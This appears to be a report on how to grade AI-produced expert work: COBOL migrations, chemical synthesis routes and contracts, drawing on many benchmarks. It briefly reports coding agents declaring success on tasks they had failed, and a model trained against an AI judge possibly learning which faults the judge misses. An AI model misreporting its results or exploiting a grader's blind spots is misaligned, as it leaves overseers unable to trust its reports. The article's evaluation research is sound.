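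A summary of the old code can help a grader notice that kind of error if it includes the limits on each number. "Divides salary by hours" is accurate but omits the important fact that the program truncates the result to two decimals. The CoSTAR system first finds the declaration of every field that a section of code uses and explains each field's format and risks. A second model then writes a summary meant to keep the size and precision limits that affect the result.

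Lin and colleagues had people rate summaries of 200 confidential sections from real business systems. A small model trained with CoSTAR scored 4% to 8% higher for accuracy, completeness and conciseness than the company's existing model, which was almost 30 times larger. These ratings don't show whether the summaries help graders find more faults.

A grader can test the claims in a summary by running the old program. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) evaluates AI-written COBOL documentation this way. To check whether the hourly rate loses its extra digits, for example, the grader would enter a salary of 1,000.00 and 150 hours and look at the stored result.

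### How far public benchmarks represent real systems

Banks and governments rarely publish their code, so many COBOL benchmarks use short exercises. Dau and colleagues built theirs, COBOL-JavaTrans, from HumanEval, a set of small Python problems. They used AI models to write COBOL solutions to 143 of the problems, corrected them by hand, and paired them with Java solutions. The best model, GPT-oss-120B, translated 89.5% of the COBOL programs into Java that passed every test. COBOL-Coder, a much smaller model that Dau and colleagues trained on COBOL, scored 83.9%. When translating Java into COBOL, COBOL-Coder scored 34.9% and the general-purpose models scored under 4%.

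The three developers then ranked unlabelled work by COBOL-Coder, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on ten tasks. COBOL-Coder came first in eight of nine rankings for translation into COBOL, but in only one of six for translation into Java. These rankings are only relative. The developers said real use would require reliable handling of file errors, knowledge of copybooks and job scripts, and the ability to resume a failed overnight job partway through. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that single-file exercises test very little of this.

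Espinasse and colleagues tried to make public test programs more realistic. Their AI agent writes a clean COBOL program from a specification, then makes it messier using 26 patterns from real payroll code. Three experts with 20 to 30 years' experience reviewed the specifications, and two others with similar experience reviewed the programs. They were impressed that AI could write COBOL for a complex business, but found the programs too clean. For example, the programs used no copybooks and clearly marked the end of every IF block, whereas older code often relies on a full stop that is easy to misplace.

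Adding the mess also changed the program's output in four of nine runs, so an evaluator who uses such a program should compare the translation with the messy version, not the original specification. When the agent had to produce longer programs, it tended to repeat nearly identical paragraphs, so a program of realistic length may still be unrealistically easy to understand.

Length has a large effect on results. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell from 91.3% on projects with under 10,000 lines to 15.3% on those with over 50,000. Larger projects may also differ in other ways, but a score from short programs is a poor predictor of performance on a whole payroll system.

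Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) has models migrate complete programs and grades the results with hidden tests. Ten of its 40 source projects are COBOL systems, with batch jobs, stored data and old file formats, that models must translate into Java. Some of these systems were written for the benchmark. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led overall, passing 69.8% of tests, and the published scores imply that the top five models each passed roughly 70% of the COBOL tests. A payroll system that got 30% of its test cases wrong would be unusable. In the 120 migrations between modern languages, Vals AI names only one model that reproduced all of a program's tested behaviour, and it did so six times.

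An AI agent's own report cannot replace such tests. Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, from a company that sells a coding agent, tested models from early 2026 on tasks in old programming languages. The best model solved 34.8% of the COBOL tasks, and in 97% of all failures the agent had declared success.

These benchmarks can help a company decide which models to try. To estimate how well a model will do on the company's own system, the company could have the model translate a few of the system's programs, including a long one, and run the old and new versions on real records.

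### What the expert should read

If the new payroll program has reproduced a full year of payslips to the cent, the expert's time is best spent on code that the tests never ran. In American Express's larger program, the tests missed 833 of 3,806 branches. Checking those at five minutes each would take 69 hours, while reading the entire program once at 300 lines an hour would take 111. If 69 hours is too long, the expert can start with branches that change pay, tax or stored records and leave those that only print a message.

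The expert should also compare every field that holds money with its counterpart in the new code, checking the number of digits, the decimal places, the sign, and what happens when a number is too large. A three-digit COBOL field, for example, may store 1,024 as 024. This check is worth doing even for code that the tests ran, because the American Express tests were poor at detecting such faults.

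Recorded inputs may contain few failures, so an expert has to read the code that handles failures. For example, if the system stops after sending half the salary payments, restarting it must not send those payments again. The expert can check the job scripts at the same time, since they often control where a failed run resumes.

A person who knows the pay rules should review every difference that the testers dismissed as harmless and every filter that removed differences automatically. A filter that ignores extra spaces is probably safe, but one that ignores differences of less than ten cents would hide the whole payroll error. The reviewer doesn't need to know COBOL, which makes the job easier to fill.

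The new code's readability needs a separate grade, as maintainers' reviews of modern code show. Some translators produce what programmers call "JOBOL", Java that keeps the structure of the old COBOL. It may calculate everyone's pay correctly but still be hard to change when the tax rules change. The company's own Java programmers can judge this by making a small change, such as adding a tax band, so that its COBOL specialists can concentrate on comparing the new program with the old one.

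## Grading small-molecule synthesis routes

Chemists can test a synthesis route by carrying it out in the lab, but that takes weeks, so most graders judge AI-written routes without testing them. In contrast, a company can run its old and new payroll programs on the same records and compare the payslips within hours.

### Planning backwards from the target

A *small molecule* is a compound of perhaps 20 to 100 atoms, whereas a protein has thousands. Most medicines taken as tablets are small molecules. A *reaction step* turns one or more compounds into the next compound on the way to the target. A *purchasable starting material* is a compound that a supplier sells.

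Chemists usually plan a route backwards from the target. Aspirin, about the shortest example, is salicylic acid with an acetyl group (a small group of atoms) attached to one of its oxygens. Removing that group on paper leaves salicylic acid, which suppliers sell, so the plan is complete after one step. For a larger medicine, the planner breaks up every piece in the same way until only materials that can be bought are left. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017) notes that such plans rarely go deeper than 15 to 20 steps, but a planner may have tens of thousands of possible reactions to choose from at each step.

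### What a chemist looks for

A chemist first asks whether each reaction would work on this molecule. A reaction that works on many similar compounds can fail on another because a bulky group blocks the reaction site.

Side reactions are easy to overlook in a written route. The last step in making paracetamol attaches an acetyl group to a nitrogen atom, but the starting material also has an oxygen atom where the group could attach. The nitrogen reacts more readily, so the step is sound. When two sites are closer in reactivity, the chemist may have to block one with a temporary *protecting group* and remove it later, which usually adds two steps.

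Many molecules also exist in left- and right-handed mirror-image forms. The antidepressant citalopram is a mixture of both forms, while escitalopram is only one. A route that produces the mixture is correct for citalopram but incomplete for escitalopram, although the two drugs look the same in a flat drawing.

The order of steps matters too. A chemist has to consider which rings to form first and when to add or protect sensitive groups (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025, *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*). Every step loses some material, so it is often better to make two halves of a molecule separately and join them late than to build the whole molecule in one long sequence.

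The standards for a route's cost, safety and scalability depend on who wants the compound. A chemist who needs a few milligrams for a test can accept an expensive reagent and a tedious purification, but a factory making tonnes can't. The factory also has to deal with heat, fumes and waste that hardly matter in a small flask. The marking scheme should therefore state the scale. Otherwise two chemists may disagree only because they assumed different scales.

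Errors compound along a route as they do in a long proof. If each of eight steps independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the whole route has a 43% chance (0.9⁸). For the route to have a 90% chance, each step would need a 98.7% chance.

### Reaching purchasable materials

The most common automatic measure is the share of targets that a planning program can trace back to purchasable materials. A longer list of materials or a longer time limit makes every target easier to solve by this measure. Segler and colleagues' program could stop at any of 423,731 compounds, but only 84,253 came from suppliers' catalogues. Chemists had used the rest at least five times in recorded reactions.

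A finished route can also contain reactions that wouldn't work. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReTRACE*, tested several planners on 30 medicines that the US regulator approved between 2020 and 2024. They counted how often each planner finished, then used an AI judge to audit the chemistry of its first-choice route:

| Planner | Finished a route | First route passed the audit |
|---|---|---|
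| Retro*, a search program | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, writing routes directly | 100% | 30.0% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 76.7% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 96.7% |

Retro* finished routes for 26 of the 30 medicines, and 16 of those routes passed the audit. Codex, a general-purpose AI agent, finished routes for all 30, but only nine passed. Ranking the two planners by finished routes alone would therefore wrongly put Codex first.

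Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter finishing test in *Rachel*. After their system, also called Rachel, completed a plan, they looked up every starting material in the public database PubChem and required evidence of a vendor for each. Rachel met this standard for 111 of 120 targets. But a vendor's listing doesn't guarantee that the compound is in stock, and the test doesn't check the reactions that turn the starting materials into the target.

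### Matching a published route

Another measure is how often a program proposes the same reaction or route as the published one. This is objective and easy to compute, but it penalises valid alternatives. For example, manufacturers made ibuprofen in six steps for years before a three-step process came into use, and a grader using the six-step route as the reference would mark the shorter one wrong.

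The same problem arises when grading single steps. For mitapivat, a medicine for an inherited anaemia, *Artificial intelligence-driven drug discovery* reports that a program's first suggestion matched the reaction in the discovery patent. The program also suggested other viable reactions. If it had ranked one of those first, it would have received no credit under a grading scheme that only checks the first suggestion against the patent.

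The results in *SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that matching scores miss a lot of sound work. In the study, AI systems proposed the last step in making each of 350 industrial molecules. Claude Opus 4.8's first proposal matched the reference for 28.0% of the molecules, and chemists found a flaw in 18.9% of its first proposals. So at least 53% of its first proposals neither matched the reference nor had a flaw that the chemists were looking for. Some of these may have been poor in other ways, but a matching score counts all of them as failures.

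The score also depends on what counts as a match. The best version of the system in *DeepRetro* (Sathyanarayana, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) matched every published ingredient for 44% of 250 reactions and at least one for 54%.

### Predicting each reaction forwards

An evaluator can also give the ingredients of each step to a separate program that predicts what they would produce. If the prediction matches the compound the route needs, this is evidence that the step would work.

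Li and colleagues used two such programs and counted a step as confirmed if both listed the right product among their ten best guesses. The programs confirmed 57.4% of Rachel's steps, but only 71.7% of the steps in the benchmark's own reference routes. Those routes averaged 3.4 steps, so if the misses were spread at random, requiring every step to pass would reject about two thirds of them. The programs had no information about reaction conditions, which can determine the product. An unconfirmed step therefore needs a closer look, but this check alone isn't enough to reject it. Feasibility scores for reactions have a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues found that theirs was close to zero for some textbook reactions.

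Agreement between planning programs is another easy check. In *ReTRACE*, 98.2% of the steps proposed by exactly two programs passed the audit, while 28.6% of the steps proposed by only one failed. But these programs are trained on similar collections of reactions and can make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues describe four molecules for which all seven specialised programs proposed the same kind of flawed step as their first choice.

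In one of these cases, the starting material had two reactive groups, an acid group and a hydroxyl group, as salicylic acid does. The plan required the hydroxyl group to react, but under the necessary conditions the acid group would react first and give a different product. The atoms in the planned reaction balance, so software that only counts atoms would miss the error.

### Two early comparisons with chemists

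In a 2018 *Nature* paper, Segler and colleagues reported one of the first blind tests of computer-planned routes. Forty-five organic chemists in China and Germany chose between two routes to the same molecule, and neither they nor the people running the test knew where each route came from. On nine targets, the chemists chose the program's route over the published one 57.0% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant preference. In a second comparison, they chose the program's routes over those of an older search method 68.2% of the time.

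The second result makes the first more convincing, because it shows the chemists could detect a difference in quality under these conditions. But nine targets is a very small sample, and the two routes to each target had the same number of steps, so the test couldn't reward a shorter plan. A chemist may also prefer one of two routes when neither would work.

The evaluation of ChemCrow, a system that connects GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, was an early sign that AI judges can be unreliable. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared ChemCrow's answers on a set of chemical tasks with those of plain GPT-4. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow, especially on harder tasks, but a GPT-4 judge gave plain GPT-4 the higher average score, typically because its answers were more fluent and looked more complete. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks,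 such as planning a synthesis of paracetamol, which it could answer largely from memory. When the chemists read its other answers closely, they found that many were factually wrong.

### ReTRACE: an audit and one chemist

ReTRACE's audit starts with software that checks whether the structures are valid and whether the route produces the target. Claude Opus 5 then judges each step separately and provisionally fails the route if any step is faulty. In the second stage, the same model gets a fresh prompt to argue as strongly as it can that the steps it judged faulty could work. If the defence succeeds, the route passes. This can save a route that failed because of a sound but unusual reaction. But because only failed routes reach the second stage, it can raise the pass rate but not lower it.

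Xie and colleagues also sorted the 497 failed routes from one set of runs by the kind of error:

| Error | Share of failed routes |
|---|---|
| Carbon atoms appear or vanish without explanation | 22.9% |
| The product has the wrong connections, positions or ring size | 34.8% |
| The reagent can't make the change shown | 9.5% |
| No known mechanism leads to the product | 32.8% |

Simple software can flag the first kind by counting carbon atoms. Most of the others require some knowledge of how the reaction works.

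One researcher with a background in synthetic chemistry checked the audit on 59 routes (274 steps) to six targets. The researcher agreed with the audit on 57 routes (kappa 0.93) and 267 steps (kappa 0.89). The audit had passed one of the two disputed routes and failed the other.

This is good evidence that the audit's verdicts make sense to a chemist. It is weaker evidence about how many flaws the audit misses, because the researcher could see its verdicts and reasons. The experts in *EduPanel* caught only 44% of an AI judge's mistakes. If the researcher caught the same share of the audit's mistakes, the two disagreements would imply four or five real mistakes among the 59 routes. A single reviewer also can't show how much chemists differ. *G2Retro as a two-step graph generative models for retrosynthesis prediction* notes that they have long disagreed substantially about how to design routes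 and which molecules are feasible to make.

Flaws that an audit misses matter most when nearly every route passes. With GPT-6.2 Astra, ReTRACE's first route passed the audit for 186 of 190 targets in another benchmark. Chemists could check that result by reading a random sample of the passed routes without seeing the audit's reasons.

Xie and colleagues also trained a smaller model, partly on planning runs whose routes had passed the audit. After training, its pass rate rose from 11 to 23 of 40 targets. The model probably became better at chemistry, but it may also have learned which faults the judge misses, as any model trained against its judge may.

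### Rachel: two AI judges and no chemists

Two language models, and no chemists, graded Rachel's routes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each marked four anonymised routes to each of 58 targets from 1 to 10. Both gave Rachel the highest average, but Opus 5 put it close to plain GPT-5.5, which is the model Rachel uses, without Rachel's planning software. Both judges gave Rachel slightly lower marks than plain GPT-5.5 for managing selectivity, the problem behind the flawed proposals in *SureRoute*.

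GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the gap between Rachel and plain GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 planned both sets of routes. The number of first places is less reliable, because Li and colleagues counted Rachel's ties for first place as wins. The comparison also covered only the 58 targets that all four methods had finished, which probably left out many of the hardest.

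These results show which routes two AI models preferred. They can't show how many of the routes a chemist would accept, and Li and colleagues say that experts have not yet assessed the routes to their most difficult targets.

### Do newer judges still prefer fluent answers?

The gap ChemCrow revealed seems much smaller with newer judges, at least for pass-or-fail verdicts on individual reactions. ReTRACE's judge rejected most of the routes Codex wrote directly and accepted more from specialised search software. In 2023, GPT-4 had instead rated the plain model above the one with tools.

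Part of the improvement may come from giving the judges much less prose that could mislead them. ChemCrow's judge compared written answers, whereas the judges for ReTRACE and Rachel worked mainly from chemical structures. None of these studies repeated ChemCrow's comparison with a current judge, so the gap may persist for written reports on routes.

AI judges can also be too harsh. Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthelite* that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes misread a reaction and marked down a sound route, so they had it score each route three times and kept the highest score. This protects sound routes but also makes faulty ones more likely to score well.

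Long routes are also harder for AI models to grade. In the 2025 study by Bran and colleagues, models scored how well routes followed a chemist's stated strategy. The small model GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance even on short routes, and nearly all the models struggled with the longest, which had up to 50 reactions. The models sometimes grouped reactions together and overlooked important details. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having the judge check each step in a separate call, then read the whole route to check the order of steps and the use of protecting groups.

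### SureRoute and DeepRetro: the developers' own chemists

The chemists who looked for flaws in *SureRoute* work for XtalPi, the company that built the system. Zhou and colleagues mention "an expert chemist" in one place and several chemists in another, so the number of graders is unclear. They also don't mention hiding from the graders which system had made each proposal.

The chemists found flaws in 4.6% of SureRoute's first proposals, compared with 14% to 20% for the seven specialised programs and 19% to 27% for three general AI models. The grading covers single steps and only two kinds of flaw: competing reactions and implausible mechanisms. If the same rates applied to every step of an eight-step route, 69% of SureRoute's routes would be free of these flaws, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 4.8.

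Another result in *SureRoute* is weaker evidence. When the company's checking software reordered the other systems' proposals, the measured flaw rate fell below 1% for all but one system. But this rate counted only flaws that the same software could detect, so chemists would have to grade the reordered proposals to find out how many flaws remained.

Chemists helped plan the routes in *DeepRetro*. The five case studies include the antibiotic erythromycin B and the blood-pressure medicine reserpine, and each took 6 to 14 runs with human guidance. The system couldn't produce the erythromycin B route without a chemist suggesting one compound along the way. For reserpine, a chemist chose the protecting groups.

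Sathyanarayana and colleagues list the human and AI contributions to each route side by side, which makes the results much easier to interpret. They don't report any blind grading or how many chemists took part. The case studies are evidence that a chemist and an AI system can plan a difficult route together, but they don't show how often the system would succeed alone. In automatic mode, the best version finished routes for 183 of 190 simpler targets, but that figure does not show whether the reactions would work.

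### What a laboratory run settles

Chemists can show that a route produces the target by running it in the laboratory, provided they identify what they made. Xie and colleagues counted a synthesis as successful only after isolating the product and confirming its structure with laboratory instruments.

Chemists made two compounds this way, one based on the cancer medicine doxorubicin and the other on dasatinib, but they changed the AI's plan first in both cases. The first plan left an acid group free to react in the wrong place and put a difficult joining step too late. The chemists protected the acid group and moved the joining step to the beginning. The seven main steps then each gave between 52% and 89% of the possible product, or about 6% overall. Both syntheses show that the plans were useful starting points, but the original plans remain untested.

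Running a synthesis in the laboratory tests the detailed instructions as well as the route. A robotic laboratory made four known compounds from ChemCrow's plans, but these plans often need corrections, such as more solvent, before the robot can run them. A person might have fixed the same problem without thinking about it.

None of these studies gives the cost of a laboratory run. Suppose a route has eight steps and each takes a chemist three days, including purification and checking the product. At eight hours a day and $100 an hour, the labour alone would cost $19,200. At the same rate, two hours spent reading the route would cost $200.

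One failed run doesn't show that a route is wrong. Suppose every step is sound, but each fails 15% of the time on a competent chemist's first attempt, because a reagent has aged or the temperature is slightly off. The first run of an eight-step route would succeed 27% of the time. With up to three independent attempts at each step, the chance would rise to 97%.

The contents of the flask help to explain why a step failed. If the main product comes from a side reaction that a grader predicted, the step is probably wrong as written, but if the starting material is unchanged, different conditions may still work. These failures are worth publishing because reaction databases contain very few. Segler and colleagues had to generate 100 million artificial failures to train their program to recognise reactions that wouldn't work.

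### From the cheapest check to the dearest

At the rates above, having a chemist read 100 eight-step routes would cost $20,000, while running all of them would cost about $1.9 million in labour. It makes sense to do the cheap checks first and save the laboratory for the few routes that someone intends to use:

1. **Check the structures with software.** Confirm that they are valid, that the route ends at the target in the correct left- or right-handed form, and that the starting materials are on sale. Flag unexplained gains or losses of atoms, since the planner may only have left out a reagent.
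2. **Look for support for each reaction.** Search for published examples and run several prediction programs. Flag unsupported steps without rejecting the route.
3. **Have an AI judge read each step, then the whole route.** Ask it to name the group that would react wrongly or the atom that would end up in the wrong place, so that a chemist can check the claim quickly.
4. **Have chemists read the routes.** To measure how good an AI system is, give them a random sample and hide the judge's verdicts. To choose a route to use, show them the flagged steps first. Mixing in some published routes to lesser-known medicines provides a human baseline.
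5. **Review cost, hazards and waste at the intended scale.** For a factory, this needs someone with manufacturing experience, who may reject a route that works perfectly well in a flask.
6. **Test the riskiest step in the laboratory.** If step seven is the doubtful one, the chemist can try it on a similar compound that is easy to buy before spending weeks on the first six.
7. **Run the whole route.** Repeat a failed step before giving up on it, confirm the structure of the product, and record every change a chemist made to the original plan.

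## Grading contracts

A lawyer can't test a contract before the parties sign it, the way a chemist can test a synthesis route in the laboratory. Its faults usually appear only when the parties have a dispute, so a badly drafted liability clause can go unnoticed for ten years if nothing goes wrong. The grader has to work out from the text what would happen in disputes that haven't arisen yet.

The right grade for a contract depends on the governing law and the client. A court in one country may enforce a clause that a court elsewhere would strike out, and a clause that binds a company may not bind a consumer. A supplier's promise to pay unlimited damages is good for the buyer but dangerous for the supplier. A marking scheme therefore has to specify the governing law and the side the grader is acting for.

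### Three sound clauses that conflict

Many serious faults lie between clauses. Suppose a parts maker's contract with a car manufacturer contains these three:

- **Clause 1 (definition):** "Liability" means liability for breach of this contract or for negligence.
- **Clause 9 (indemnity):** The supplier will reimburse the buyer for all claims by third parties that defective parts cause.
- **Clause 14 (cap):** The supplier's total Liability will not exceed $500,000.

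A lawyer could accept each of these clauses on its own. But suppose a faulty sensor injures several drivers, and the manufacturer pays them $3 million and claims the money back from the supplier under clause 9. The supplier argues that a defective part is a breach of contract, so the cap applies and it owes $500,000. The manufacturer argues that clause 9 applies whether or not anyone broke the contract, so the payment isn't "Liability" and isn't capped. The parties now need a court to decide who bears the other $2.5 million.

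A clause-by-clause checklist would pass this contract:

| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract define its key terms? | Clause 1 | Pass |
| Does the supplier cover third-party claims? | Clause 9 | Pass |
| Does the contract cap the supplier's liability? | Clause 14 | Pass |

The contract leaves unclear whether the cap applies to the indemnity. One sentence in clause 14 would settle it, but somebody has to read the three clauses together to notice the omission.

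AI models can also get full marks on tests of finding clauses without comparing any two clauses. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, asked models to extract the text relevant to 41 kinds of clause from real commercial contracts.

### How lawyers check an answer

For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work. One compares each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. Another lists the key elements first, so if a clause has five exceptions, all five must appear in the answer. A third follows the citations, searches the contract for related words in case the answer missed something, then scrolls through the whole document. The fourth also considers how separate provisions and definitions affect each other, which would expose the conflict above.

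Enguehard and colleagues, most of whom work at the legal AI company Robin AI, built an AI judge that imitates the first steps. It grades answers to questions about a contract, not the contract itself. The judge splits an answer into "legal data points", each a single claim that a lawyer can check. It labels each point correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important points the answer left out.

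In one example, the question is about payment terms. The judge finds two correct points and one irrelevant one, and notes that the answer omits the supplier's right to suspend the service if the customer pays late. Correctness is the share of correct points among the correct and incorrect ones, here 2/2, or 100%. Relevance combines the share of correct points among correct and irrelevant ones (2/3) with the share of correct points among correct and missing ones (2/3), which gives a score of 67%.

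The judge's scores correlated with lawyers' scores as follows:

| | Robin AI's own data | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.37 | 0.35 |

These correlations are mostly weak. On Robin AI's data, the judge's correctness score still matched the lawyers' 95% of the time, after rounding down to the nearest quarter point. But over 90% of answers are typically fully correct, so a judge that approved everything would have done nearly as well. The 0.70 correlation may be partly due to the 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers wrote and added to the public set, since deliberate errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model might do better.

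Splitting answers into separate points also seemed to help human graders agree. Two lawyers agreed on correctness for 77% of 150 answers when they used a five-point scale, and for 88% when they labelled the separate points, though part of that gain may come from the change of scale. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. Lawyers can usually settle whether a statement matches the contract, but deciding what a client needs to know takes judgement.

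Enguehard and colleagues estimate that lawyers could save up to half their reviewing time on Robin AI's data by skipping answers that the judge scores highly. Because the correlation is only 0.26, an evaluator who tries this should have lawyers read a random sample of the skipped answers.

### How far experts agree on longer legal work

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on Chinese legal practice: advising members of the public, analysing cases, and drafting complaints and defences for court. Grading this work, like grading contracts, requires a lawyer to weigh many points in a long document. In a trial of possible AI judges, at least three experts graded each response. Each expert's marks correlated with the group's average at 0.84 to 0.88.

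Those figures overstate the agreement because each expert's own mark is part of the average. Even three people marking at random would each have a correlation of about 0.58 with their average. If there are three experts whose marks vary equally, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, then

correlation with the group average = √[(1 + 2*r*) / 3].

Correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 with the average therefore imply only about 0.56 to 0.67 between two experts. By the same reasoning, a fourth expert, whose mark isn't in the average, would have a correlation with it of roughly 0.66 to 0.76. That is a fairer standard for the AI judges, whose marks weren't in the average either:

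| AI judge | Case analysis | Court documents | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Shi and colleagues chose Gemini, which did about as well as a fourth expert would, or better, on all three tasks. GPT-5.1 was just as good at grading case analysis but poor at grading consultations, so success on one legal task is weak evidence of success on another. The result closest to contract drafting is the least certain, because it rests on 20 court documents, and Gemini's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.88.

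In the drafting task, models also tended to follow a client's instructions even when these were legally unsound, for example by drafting a lawsuit on behalf of someone with no right to sue. The same fault can occur in contracts, and a grader who checks only whether a draft follows its instructions would reward it.

### Why the worst fault matters more than the average

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small AI models draft 22 types of clause, with prompts that targeted 34 kinds of legal failure. These include invalid terms, missing exceptions, terms that contradict each other and unfair allocation of risk. Each clause received nine scores from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to cause litigation):

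- legal soundness
- clear expression
- completeness
- fit with the deal
- compliance with regulations
- allocation of risk
- consistency with the rest of the contract
- formal drafting quality
- robustness to changes in the prompt

The final score is the worst of the nine:

risk level = max(score₁, score₂, …, score₉).

Suppose a clause scores 1 on eight parts but 4 on legal soundness, because a court probably wouldn't enforce it. Its average is 1.33. Another clause, which is usable, scores 2 on everything and averages 2. Lower scores are better, so the average ranks the first clause higher, while the worst-score rule gives it a 4 and the usable clause a 2. The difference matters especially for AI drafts because the models did best on form, structure and fit with the deal.

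By this rule, 24% of the clauses were ready to use and 23% were at level 4, meaning problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven of nearly 9,000 reached level 5. Clauses for consumer contracts were at level 4 more often (27%) than those for contracts between businesses (22%) or with governments (19%). Clauses on liability limits, indemnities, intellectual property, service interruptions, jurisdiction and data protection caused the most trouble.

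A panel of three AI judges produced the scores, and humans reviewed about a tenth of them. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have gained much from this, since it had the largest share of high-risk clauses. The models wrote each clause separately, so the study can't show how often the clauses of a full contract would conflict.

The worst-score rule also makes grading more sensitive to false alarms. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 4 on each of the nine parts, 37% of sound clauses will get at least one 4. A lawyer should therefore confirm the fault that decides the score, which takes much less time than grading all nine parts.

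### Following a term sheet and finding what to raise

A model can draft well from instructions and still be a poor reviewer. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested an open model for Japanese law, including an add-on trained for contract work, on material from the Japanese government's model contracts. In drafting, the model scored 0.829 for implementing a *term sheet* (the list of points the parties have agreed), but in reviewing it scored 0.240 for finding the points made in the official commentary on a clause.

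The two scores come from the same collection of contracts and the same AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and both measure how much of a list the model covered. But the model is given the term sheet, which lists everything it has to include, while it can't see the reviewer's list and has to think of those points itself. The scores therefore don't show that the model is three and a half times better at drafting. A contract could also implement every line of the term sheet and still contain the $2.5 million conflict.

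One review item was a trademark licence. The commentary warns that anyone can ask for the registration to be cancelled if the licensee misuses the mark. The model raised general points, such as missing royalties and an unclear scope, and covered only one of the three points on the list. A sensible objection that isn't in the commentary earns nothing, so 0.240 may understate how useful the reviews were. Even Opus 5.5, which was grading its own work, scored only 0.475 on reviewing, compared with 0.978 on drafting. The drafting scores come from six contracts and the review scores from 93 clauses.

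Shin also tried to improve the reviews by planting one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, in sound clauses and training the model on reviews that found them. The review score stayed almost the same, at 0.242. Shin attributes this to the commentary's emphasis on consequences for start-ups, such as a later sale of the company, which the planted problems didn't cover.

### When every criterion must pass

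The Legal Agent Benchmark grades complete pieces of legal work much more strictly. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks with over 75,000 yes-or-no criteria, about 60 per task. An output passes only if it meets every criterion, because a report that finds eight of ten risks could still miss the one that changes the price of the deal. Harvey, which released the benchmark, builds AI agents for lawyers.

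In one task, the AI agent reviews the contracts of a fictional software company before a $458 million takeover and reports which ones the change of ownership would affect. The task's author planted nine legal issues in them, and 57 criteria check whether the report finds the issues, rates their severity, calculates the money at stake and recommends what to do. One criterion requires the report to reconcile inconsistent definitions in different agreements. So a checklist can cover a conflict between documents if its author already knows about it.

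*Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) adds 500 contract tasks to the benchmark. In one, the other side has returned a services agreement with new changes. The agent has to accept terms the parties already agree on, negotiate those within its authority, reject a right to terminate after a single bad month, and refer the choice of governing law to a person. The criteria also cover edits the agent should not make, which matters because a reviewer who rewrites everything can reopen points the parties have settled.

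The strict rule, under which work passes only if it meets every criterion, gives much lower scores than counting the criteria met. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) averages the verdicts of two AI judges on 120 private tasks. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. With 60 criteria per task, it would have passed about 10% if its misses were independent, so they were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

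The rule also magnifies grading mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a perfect output meets, that output has only a 55% chance of passing all 60. An unsolvable criterion is worse, because every output fails it. Harvey has since removed 17 such criteria from the private tasks. They could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Some criteria concern formatting, so a misplaced heading can fail an output just as a missed liability can. It would be better to let only serious faults block a pass, as FrontierCode does for software.

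Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* takes severity into account for one kind of fault. Three AI judges check the criteria, and the task scores zero if the output contains an invented statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor inventions don't affect the score. This changes the ranking considerably:

| Model | Criteria met | Serious inventions per task | Final score |
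|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark met the most criteria of the three but made far more serious fabrications, which grading against a list of required points wouldn't catch. Thomson Reuters (2026), which has its own legal benchmark, warns of a similar fault, in which an answer cites a real authority that doesn't support its claim.

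### Dividing the work

Before anyone grades a contract, the evaluator should write down the client's side, the governing law, the agreed terms and anything the client would refuse to sign. The graders can then divide the work:

| What to check | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Undefined terms and broken cross-references | Software |
| Whether each agreed term appears, with the right amounts and dates | AI judge or junior lawyer |
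| Whether each required clause is present | AI judge or junior lawyer |
| Liability caps, exclusions, indemnities, insurance and the definitions they use, read together | Senior lawyer |
| Termination, intellectual property, data protection, governing law and disputes | Senior lawyer who knows the relevant law |
| Any clause that is unusual for this type of contract | Senior lawyer |

If someone else checks the contract against a list, the senior lawyer can spend the time saved on how the clauses work together.

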